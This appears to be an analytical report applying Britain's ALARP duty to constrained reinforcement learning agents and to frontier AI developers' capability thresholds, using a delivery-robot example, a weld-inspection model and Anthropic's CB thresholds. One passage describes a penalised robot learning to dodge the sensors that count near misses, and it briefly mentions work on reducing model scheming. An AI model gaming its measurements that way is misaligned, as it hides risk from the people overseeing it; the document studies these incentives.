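Engineers who aim for a measured cost of 20 under a limit of 25 protect themselves against bad luck in testing, but their agent still has no reason to go below 20. Designers can bring it closer to a British employer's duty to keep reducing risk by lowering the limit, penalising cost even within the limit, or fixing an acceptable reward and having the agent minimise cost. Penalising cost comes closest to that duty, but employers also have to look for precautions that nobody has put in the model.

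### Lowering the limit

Fan and colleagues' proof applies to any limit that binds, so if designers lower the limit d, the agent still uses all the risk the new limit allows. The delivery robot, which chooses among a slow, a medium and a fast route (S, M and F), would still take F as often as it could within that limit.

This works well if the designers know where to put the limit. At 0.2 the robot takes M all the time, which is probably what its managers want. Down to 0.2, the robot gives up 1.43 parcels for each near miss it avoids, but below 0.2 it gives up 30. Designers who chose 0.15 to be cautious would give up 1.5 parcels an hour to avoid 0.05 near misses. A company with robots in several towns would need a different limit for each town, because the routes differ.

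### Charging for cost below the limit

Designers can instead keep the limit and have the agent

maximise J_r(π) − k·v·J_c(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here v is the value of avoiding one unit of cost, measured in units of reward, and k is the disproportion factor. If the company thinks a near miss is as bad as losing one parcel, v is 1. Each near miss then takes k parcels off the robot's score, however far the robot is below its limit.

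| k·v | Score on S | Score on M | Score on F | Robot's choice | Near misses per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 57% M, 43% F | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 12.4 | 11.3 | M | 0.2 |
| 40 | 6 | 5 | −22 | S | 0.1 |

When k·v is 1, F has the best score, so the robot uses F as much as the limit allows, just as it did without k·v in its objective. When k·v is 3, the robot chooses M and leaves more than half its limit unused. It chooses S only if k·v is above 30. If v is 1, whether the robot uses up the limit depends on the disproportion factor, k.

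The multiplier, λ, fell whenever the robot became cautious, but the designers hold k·v fixed. If k·v is 1, λ must add another 0.43 parcels per near miss to keep the robot within its limit. If k·v is 3, λ is zero and the robot still prefers M.

This is the gross disproportion test applied to a choice of route. Moving the robot from its mix of M and F to M alone loses 0.43 parcels an hour and prevents 0.3 near misses. With v at 1, the loss is 1.43 times the benefit, so a company with a factor of 2 or 3 would have to switch.

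### Choosing the factor

The law gives no value for k, but at the Sizewell B inquiry John Locke suggested up to 3 for workers and from about 2 to 10 for the public. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors started from these figures, and its inspectors of other major hazards used similar ones. Slides from a pipeline operators' meeting, UKOPA (2006), put the factor at "rarely" more than about 30. If v were 1, the robot would switch to S at a price of about 30 too.

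The effect of k depends on v. This table gives the robot's near misses per hour for several values of each.

| Value of avoiding a near miss (v), in parcels | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the designers set v to 0.1, the robot stays at its limit even with Locke's highest disproportion factor. If they set it to 4, the robot stays well below the limit without any disproportion factor. HSE asks firms to vary the uncertain inputs in a cost-benefit analysis and see whether the answer changes, especially when they are using the analysis to justify refusing a precaution. Designers could vary v in the same way.

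A single k is also too simple. HSE believes the factor should rise with the risk but has no formula for how fast. Suppose k rises steadily from 2 when there are no near misses to 10 at the limit of 0.5, and v is 0.2. The charge for the next near miss then rises from 0.4 parcels to 2, and passes 1.43 when the robot has about 0.32 near misses an hour. The robot takes on no more risk beyond that point, which means taking F about 17 per cent of the time. It would have used the whole limit with k fixed at 2 and kept to M with k fixed at 10.

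The factor may soon fall in Britain, if the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's proposal to drop gross disproportion becomes law. Burges Salmon traces the proposal to the judgment in *Quantum v Baker*, which called the present test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The UK government has accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle. World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* reports that the reforms should be complete by the end of 2027, if Parliament passes the legislation in time. If a company with v at 1 cut k from 2 to 1, its robot's near misses would rise from 0.2 an hour back to 0.5.

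### Where the formula and the regulators' test differ

The formula can give a different answer from HSE's method of comparing options. HSE tells its staff to compare each option with the present situation, and expects the firm to adopt whichever leaves the least risk, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. Suppose the robot already has 0.5 near misses an hour, v is 1 and k is 10. Switching to S would lose 3.43 parcels an hour and prevent 0.4 near misses, or about 8.6 parcels for each near miss prevented. That is less than 10, so on a literal reading of HSE's guidance the company has to use S. But the formula selects M, because going from M to S loses 30 parcels for each further near miss prevented.

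The formula's answer seems more sensible, and HSE's other advice gives it some support. For a new installation, HSE starts the comparison from an option already known to be reasonably practicable. If that option is M, S fails the test. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which covers design, recommends starting with the safest option and working down, looking for sudden changes in risk or sacrifice. The loss of three parcels an hour between M and S is one such change.

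ONR doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument for ALARP, and it says a firm can't use one to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. Keeping the limit, d, in the formula deals with intolerable risk, because no amount of reward can then justify exceeding d. Poor engineering is harder to rule out, because designers can apply the formula to a badly designed robot's routes as easily as to a well-designed one's.

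Penalizing every near miss also gives the agent a constant reason to lower the recorded number. With only a limit, an agent below it gains nothing from avoiding the sensors that count near misses, but with the penalty it gains k·v for each near miss they fail to record, even far below the limit. If the robot's sensors work badly at dusk, it may learn to take F at dusk. Raising k to make the robot safer also strengthens this incentive.

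### Fixing the reward and minimising cost

Designers who find v hard to set can decide how much reward is enough and have the agent

minimise J_c(π) subject to J_r(π) ≥ R

where R is the lowest acceptable reward. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) mainly uses this form. With R at 13 parcels an hour, the delivery robot chooses M. With R at 12, it takes S a third of the time and has about 0.17 near misses an hour. It now delivers exactly 12 parcels, because it gives up any parcel above the minimum for even a tiny reduction in near misses. Designers who set R too low therefore get a robot that is too cautious to be useful.

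*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) uses the same problem as one of two alternating training stages. Training starts with a cost budget larger than the intended limit. In the first stage, the agent earns as much reward as it can within the budget. In the second, it cuts its cost as far as it can without earning less reward than it just achieved. The cost it reaches becomes the next budget, and the stages repeat until the reward and the cost settle.

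Ma and colleagues aim to improve training rather than to apply ALARP. Like Xu and colleagues with their extra allowance, they loosen the budget early on so that the agent doesn't get stuck in behaviour that is safe but earns little reward. If the agent settles above the limit, they move it to the most similar policy with a lower cost. If it settles far below, they call it too conservative and enlarge the budget. When there are several limits, they skip the cost-reduction stage once the agent meets all of them, although an employer's duty to look for further reductions would still apply at that point.

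They tested the method on four navigation tasks with a limit of 25, training five agents on each. The table compares it with IPO, the method they built on, and CPO. Each entry gives the average reward and then the average cost.

| Task | Ma and colleagues | IPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives to goals | 26.5, 26.9 | 25.5, 27.5 | 19.8, 27.7 |
| Car drives in a circle | 14.0, 24.3 | 13.9, 26.8 | 13.8, 35.1 |
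| Point drives to goals | 22.4, 26.7 | 20.8, 27.9 | 17.2, 26.4 |
| Point drives in a circle | 27.1, 1.1 | 31.5, 6.2 | 32.7, 12.9 |

On the first three tasks, their agents earned more reward than the IPO and CPO agents but finished slightly above the limit on two. Ma and colleagues treat costs closer to the limit as better, so on the first task they rank their own 26.9 above Lagrangian PPO's 21.0, even though only Lagrangian PPO met the limit.

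Ma and colleagues treat their agents' result on the fourth task, a final cost of 1.1, as a weakness because the reward was lower. The agents earned 5.6 fewer units of reward than CPO and incurred 11.8 fewer units of cost, so they gave up about 0.48 units of reward for each unit of cost avoided. If avoiding a unit of cost is worth more than that, they were the better agents.

Ma and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot to walk with a limit of 2 on each of eight costs, only three of which had much effect on the reward. The robot earned 9 per cent more reward than one trained with IPO, but those three costs were also higher than the IPO robot's, though still below 2. Since every method met the limits, they compared the methods on reward alone.

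Designers who wanted to reduce risk further could borrow the risk-reduction stage and run it last. If they required the delivery robot to keep delivering all of its 13.43 parcels an hour, it could remove only risk that doesn't increase deliveries, and these three routes have none. If they let it deliver 3 per cent fewer parcels, it could cut near misses from 0.5 to 0.22 an hour, but letting it deliver 10 per cent fewer would cut them only to 0.17. Someone would have to notice that this small extra gain in safety didn't justify the lost deliveries, whereas a robot penalised for each near miss would stop at M.

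### A safer route appears

A limit of 0.2, a penalty of 3 parcels per near miss and a minimum of 13 parcels an hour all lead the robot to choose M, but their effects differ when its options improve. Suppose the company opens a new route, N, with 0.05 near misses and 12.9 parcels an hour.

| Instruction | New choice | Near misses per hour | Parcels per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.2 | 82% N, 18% F | 0.2 | 13.09 |
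| Price of 3 parcels per near miss | N | 0.05 | 12.9 |
| At least 13 parcels an hour | 91% N, 9% F | 0.13 | 13 |

Under the lower limit, the robot uses the safer route so that it can make more trips on F and stay within the limit, and pedestrians are no safer. With the penalty, it delivers 0.1 fewer parcels an hour and has a quarter as many near misses as before. The fixed reward reduces near misses by about half as much as the penalty does.

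Even with a penalty on near misses, a safety improvement doesn't always make pedestrians safer. Suppose that, instead of opening N, the company fits the robot with a bell that halves near misses on every route. At a penalty of 2 per near miss, the robot had been using M. With the bell, F has 0.45 near misses an hour and scores 13.1, while M scores 12.8, so the robot switches to F. The bell therefore raises near misses from 0.2 an hour to 0.45. At a penalty of 3, the robot would have stayed on M, and the bell would have reduced near misses to 0.1 an hour.

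This is correct by the formula, because keeping to M would now mean giving up 2.9 parcels for each near miss avoided. HSE also lets firms relax their precautions when circumstances change, as long as the risk remains ALARP. But it expects a new installation to be no riskier than the best existing practice for a comparable purpose. By the same reasoning, a company starting a new fleet with bells would have trouble defending 0.45 near misses an hour if other fleets had only 0.2 without bells.

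### What the developer has to do

Under ONR's test, a firm asks what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do it. The priced objective helps answer the second question for the options in the model. The robot can't answer the first by choosing among S, M and F, so a person has to think of other measures, such as the bell, a soft bumper, a lower top speed or deliveries at night. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for major-hazard sites, firms have a continuing duty to review their risks and challenge their existing precautions. A developer who trains an agent once and leaves it running does neither, even if the values of k and v are right.

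Good practice is also hard to fit into the formula. If other operators keep their robots to walking pace near schools, HSE would not let a company drop the practice because a calculation favoured higher speeds. Designers could add the rule as a separate constraint that no reward can outweigh. They would have to keep it up to date, since HSE warns that good practice can become obsolete and that even a universal practice may not be good enough.

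The duty also falls on an organisation, which must be able to defend its decisions. HSE finds it difficult to see how a firm could show that a risk is ALARP without referring to the options it discarded. Training a network does not produce a list of these options. The developer could make one by training the robot at several penalty levels and recording the parcels and near misses at each. The list would also include the physical changes the developer considered and its reasons for rejecting any of them.

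These are good reasons not to call an agent ALARP because of its objective, but a developer can still meet the duty partly by choosing the objective well. HSE's guidance counts the "definition of operating parameters" as part of design, which HSE considers the stage with the most scope for reducing risk. An objective that determines how often a robot takes the dangerous route seems to belong in the same category, although HSE was not writing about trained agents.

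On that view, a developer who trains the robot under a bare limit has to explain why it did not add a penalty for near misses, which would prevent 60 per cent of them and lose 3 per cent of the parcels. The developer would have to show that 1.43 parcels is grossly more than preventing a near miss is worth, and that would be hard to justify to people who walk along the route.

### The risk of trusting a model

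A firm can also apply ALARP to its decision to use a model at all. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, show how to do this for complex models in engineering. Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation. They define model risk as the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs, including the wrong ones:

model risk = sum of (chance of each situation × chance of each output in that situation × resulting cost)

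The firm calculates this for each way of working, including its existing one, and chooses the lowest.

Their example is a neural network that classifies X-ray images of welds as sound or as having one of three defects: cracks, pores, or lack of penetration, where the weld metal has not filled the joint. On 246 test images, it classified 7 of 45 porous welds and 2 of 64 cracked ones as sound. It made no mistakes on the 60 welds that lacked penetration.

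Di Francesco and colleagues compared three ways of checking the images. An inspector could check every image for £350 each, and they assumed the inspector made no mistakes. The network could work alone. In a hybrid arrangement, the inspector could check only the images in which the network detected a crack or a lack of penetration. The expected costs per image, including repairs and failures, were as follows.

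| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The network correctly classified all 60 images of welds that lack penetration, but 60 images are too few to rule out an occasional miss. The analysis therefore allows for about a 1 in 64 chance that the network passes such a weld as sound. With an assumed average failure cost of £97,500, this adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each of these welds. A firm that has tested its model only lightly will calculate a higher risk, even if the tests found no errors.

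More testing could reduce that uncertainty. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that further testing would be worth at most £5,107, even if it removed all doubt about the network's reliability. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no result would change which arrangement is cheapest. They say model risk has reached ALARP when further testing would cost more than it is worth.

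That is a break-even test, with k equal to 1, and it is weaker than the present British one. If defects are equally divided among the three kinds, the hybrid arrangement has the lowest expected cost once more than about 84.5 per cent of welds are sound. If 90 per cent are sound, having the inspector check every image would, for every 1,000 welds, cost about £276,000 more on the sound ones and save about £167,000 on the defective ones. The extra cost is 1.65 times the saving, so a firm using the break-even test would choose the hybrid. If most of the £167,000 represents harm to people, a firm with a disproportion factor of 2 would have to pay for the inspector to check every image.

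Di Francesco and colleagues treat the calculation as only part of the duty. They also want the firm to look for ways the model could fail, watch for changes in the data after the model goes into use, assign responsibility for it and record why further reductions would be disproportionate. In the weld example, they altered an image of a defective weld until the network classified it as sound, to see which parts of the image the network relied on. An engineer can use such a search to find failures that nobody thought to include in the table of costs.

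## Risk thresholds for frontier AI developers

The firm in the weld example could calculate an expected cost for each way of using its neural network. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, can rarely estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster. Most instead set thresholds for what a model can do. For instance, a developer might promise extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon.

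*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares these thresholds with the limits used in older industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, chose that figure, which limits how often people come to harm. A capability threshold mainly shows that harm is possible, without accounting for how many people would try to cause it or what other obstacles they would face.

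Developers also differ in what they do at a threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some, such as Meta, use thresholds as tripwires and would stop development or withhold the model if it crossed one. Such a threshold is close to a tolerability limit, although it isn't expressed as a numerical level of risk. Anthropic and OpenAI instead add stricter safeguards at each threshold, so a model may pass every one as long as it has the required safeguards.

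### Just below a threshold

Suppose a developer scores each model on how much it would help someone planning an attack. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1 in 1,000,000 for each point. At a score of 50, the developer adds safeguards that stop nine in ten attacks.

| Score | Safeguards | Yearly chance of an attack, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10 |
| 49 | No | 49 |
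| 51 | Yes | 5.1 |
| 100 | Yes | 10 |

The model just below the threshold is the most dangerous in the table. An activity below a tolerability limit is always less risky than one above it, but when a threshold triggers safeguards, a model below it can be riskier than one above it. A developer that lowered a model's score from 51 to 49 to save the cost of the safeguards would make an attack almost ten times more likely.

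A British employer could not leave out the safeguards for a model that scored 49 just because the threshold was 50. The safeguards would prevent 44 attacks per million years at a score of 49 and 46 at a score of 51, so if they are reasonably practicable for one model, they almost certainly are for the other.

Some developers count only the risk a new model adds beyond what is already available. The baseline may be an internet search, the developer's previous model or a competitor's. If each new model may add 10 per cent to the risk of the last, the risk after ten models is 2.6 times higher, even though each one passed. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise undetected this way. In British nuclear regulation a moving benchmark had the opposite effect, because the Health and Safety Executive tightened the Basic Safety Objective for workers after their doses fell.

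### Two lines for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two thresholds to decide whether a model needs extra protection against people who want to make chemical or biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Neither definition includes a probability of an attack.

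In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model. Anthropic treated the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. The company found the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

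According to gentic.news, which argues that such frameworks are flawed, Anthropic introduced protections in response to both the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. If so, the company did more than its own verdict required. An operator that treated CB-2 as a target would have stopped at the CB-1 protections. Anthropic has also released the model's successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Their *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

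Less capable models between the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds get a standard package of protections. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as CB-1 but not CB-2, and then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections. A single package is simple to run, but it doesn't get stronger as models get closer to CB-2.

The outcome for a borderline model depends on how the developer handles uncertainty. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold then in force, so it deployed the model under the stricter safeguards. Uncertainty counted against the developer, as it does against an employer under the Edwards test. For Mythos 5 and CB-2, the uncertain verdict was "not crossed", although this matters less if gentic.news is right about the extra protections.

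Evidence that a model has crossed such a line is also hard to produce. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic again placed below CB-2, and pointed out that the company depends on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced in May. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement make a verdict of "not crossed" more likely, and suggests intermediate warning levels. With such levels, a developer could at least take some action before it was sure that a model had crossed the line.

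Developers can also rewrite a threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed this to models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet. Under the old wording, it would have been more difficult to explain why a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers had not reached CB-2.

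### How much margin to leave

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out safety margins. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) propose several in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They would set the threshold for intolerable risk where a model "substantially" increases the danger, before the increase becomes "severe". If the concern is a model as capable as a human expert, they suggest setting the threshold well below that level, perhaps halfway. They think margins matter most when anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because the developer can't withdraw them later.

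They also think some thresholds should give no credit for safeguards, because users can get round virtually all of them with clever prompts or remove them by further training. That would be a serious objection to the ladder. In the example above, the model that scored 100 was tolerable only because its safeguards stopped nine attacks in ten. If they stopped only half, the figure would be 50 per million, slightly worse than the unprotected model at 49.

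Raman and colleagues also let developers choose how to treat uncertain measurements. Suppose the threshold is a 20-point rise in the share of volunteers who complete a dangerous task with the model's help, and a trial finds a rise of 12 points with a standard error of 6. A developer who looks only at the average would pass the model, but one who looks at the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, about 24 points, couldn't pass it yet. Raman and colleagues would have the second developer run a larger trial. With four times as many volunteers, the standard error would halve, and if the average stayed at 12, the upper end would fall to about 18.

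With a lower threshold, the most dangerous model without safeguards poses less risk, but it is still the one just below the threshold. If the developer in the first example added safeguards at 25 points instead of 50, that model would pose about half as much risk. Lowering a trained agent's cost limit had a similar result.

Raman and colleagues want developers to respond to a small increase in risk with more testing and "adequate investment in alignment and mitigation" before it becomes substantial. They don't consider every detectable increase intolerable, partly because developers who expect a penalty for any positive result would have a reason not to run sensitive tests. Their recommendation comes closer to a duty to act below the limit than most company thresholds do, but its purpose is to keep small increases from growing into large ones, and it includes no test of how much a developer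 must spend once the risk is tolerable.

### The European code

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. A developer that signs must define measurable tiers of capability for each main risk, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It may add estimates of risk but need not base the tiers on them. It must then justify how it uses the tiers to decide that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

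The code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin has to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users get round or switch off. The developer must explain the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also act if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable. The code therefore requires some attention to risks just below the limit. One of its opening principles also makes scrutiny proportionate to risk, much as ONR's scrutiny increases as risk approaches the BSL.

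The code's commitments on accepting risk and on safety measures do not require a developer to reduce risk further once it is acceptable. Developers must complete a four-step process before release, and at the last step they add safeguards only if they have found the risk unacceptable. Raman and colleagues quote an earlier draft, from December 2024, that required developers to set out when they would not proceed for lack of safeguards. One such reason was failure at "appropriately mitigating risk that is below an unacceptable level". The final text's rules on whether to proceed include no matching condition.

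The opening principles add some pressure, because developers who sign recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art and that they should continue to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life. This could work somewhat like the British regulators' reliance on good practice, since a developer that left out a measure its competitors used would have to explain why. But the principles don't require the developer to compare the cost of a further measure with the risk it would remove.

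How much the missing duty matters depends on what a developer means by "acceptable". If developers use the word in HSE's sense, for risks of around 1 in 1,000,000 a year, there may be little risk left worth reducing. If they mean the most risk that society would tolerate, the code lets them stop reducing it at a level where HSE told employers they could not stop. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the level themselves, though they must do so in advance and so can't adjust it to suit a particular release.

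### ALARP in a safety case

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want developers to draw more on established safety engineering in their safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their view, safety cases for frontier AI focus on release and in effect argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers also rely on tests, but they mainly argue from the decisions they made throughout the design to prevent accidents.

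Under their proposal, a developer would first try to eliminate each hazard, then make it less likely or less harmful, and then record what risk remains and who accepted it. They mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut a measure of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They say the developer might accept the remaining risk. Under ALARP, it would first have to show that reducing that risk further was not reasonably practicable. A developer that only had to meet a threshold of, say, 2 per cent would not have to check whether further reduction was practicable.

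This is a good reason to apply ALARP to AI, because developers make many of the choices that affect risk long before they test a model, such as whether to remove dangerous material from the training data. By the time they find that a finished model is just below a threshold, the cheapest change left may be to filter its answers, as adding an instrument was for the chemical engineers.

The difficulty is weighing cost against risk. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. They think ALARP eases the problem, because a developer could deploy a system once the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But that benefit is the reduction in probability multiplied by the severity of the harm. If the severity is infinite, any reduction has infinite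 benefit, so no cost could be disproportionate. The developer would have to take every precaution that helped, including not building the model.

Someone could cap the harm at the deaths of all 8 billion people alive, which would come to £8,000 trillion at HSE's 2001 value of £1 million a life. A measure that cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000,000,000 would then be worth £8 million, and with a disproportion factor of ten a developer would have to pay up to £80 million for it. If the cut were 1 in 1,000,000, the developer would have to pay up to £80 billion. No test of a model can distinguish between those two reductions, so the answer would depend almost entirely on who estimated the probability. The calculation also leaves out everyone who might have been born later.

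ALARP can still be useful to a developer that doesn't put a monetary value on extinction, because the developer could follow good practice and record its hazards and the precautions it rejected. But Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established standards that engineers in other fields use to derive their safety requirements. Until it has them, "good practice" will largely mean whatever the leading developers already do.

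### Are the thresholds weaker than older ones?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, think developers should not be setting thresholds at all. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year from nuclear power, the same as HSE's later limit for the public. He also proposed a "design target" far below that limit for designers to aim for. The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote gives this target both as 1 in 100 million and as 0.1 deaths per million people, but the second figure is ten times higher than the first.

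He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision and use talk of an arms race with China to justify accepting more danger. They criticise promises that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" when the company gives no probability and doesn't define the catastrophe. Their main concern is military use, where they want engineers to assess each system for a specific job instead of relying on general tests of a model.

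Their case that the thresholds are vague and self-chosen is strong. It is harder to show that the thresholds are weaker, because one with no figure for risk can't be compared with 1 in 10,000. If anyone could work out the risk, a company's threshold might be stricter than a nuclear limit. Developers can also reply that made-up numbers would be worse than none. Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare catastrophes may give only a very broad range, and they recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. The developers' reply doesn't address the complaint about who decides, since an elected body could choose a capability threshold as easily as a numerical one.

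### Do developers work up to the line?

Ziosi and colleagues document missing margins, and Khlaaf and Myers West document missing numbers, but neither work shows a developer training a model up to a threshold and stopping there, and nor do the system cards. A trained agent uses its whole allowance because using more of it brings more reward. An AI company gains from generally more capable models, but it may gain little from one that is better at designing weapons.

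Some of Anthropic's actions suggest that it does not treat safety limits as targets. It let its models pass CB-1 and added protections, so CB-1 was not a ceiling. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. That reduces risk at its source, although it would also help a company that only wanted to stay under CB-2. In February 2026, SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* quoted Anthropic as saying that it had expected its next models to come close to a threshold for automating AI research, and had therefore committed to extra reports on the risk of sabotage.

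There is more reason to worry about how developers decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold than about how they train it. A developer whose model is near a threshold can save money and time by finding that the model hasn't crossed it, and the developer usually designs the tests and judges the results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that after the model's release the forecaster Peter Wildeford criticised Anthropic for having flimsy grounds to decide that it had not reached the next safety level. Wildeford also objected that the company had used the model to debug the software that tested it. Neither complaint proves that the decision was wrong or that Anthropic wanted a particular answer. To find out, outsiders would need successive models' scores on the same tests and a dated record of every change to the tests and thresholds. They could then see whether results collect just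 below a threshold.
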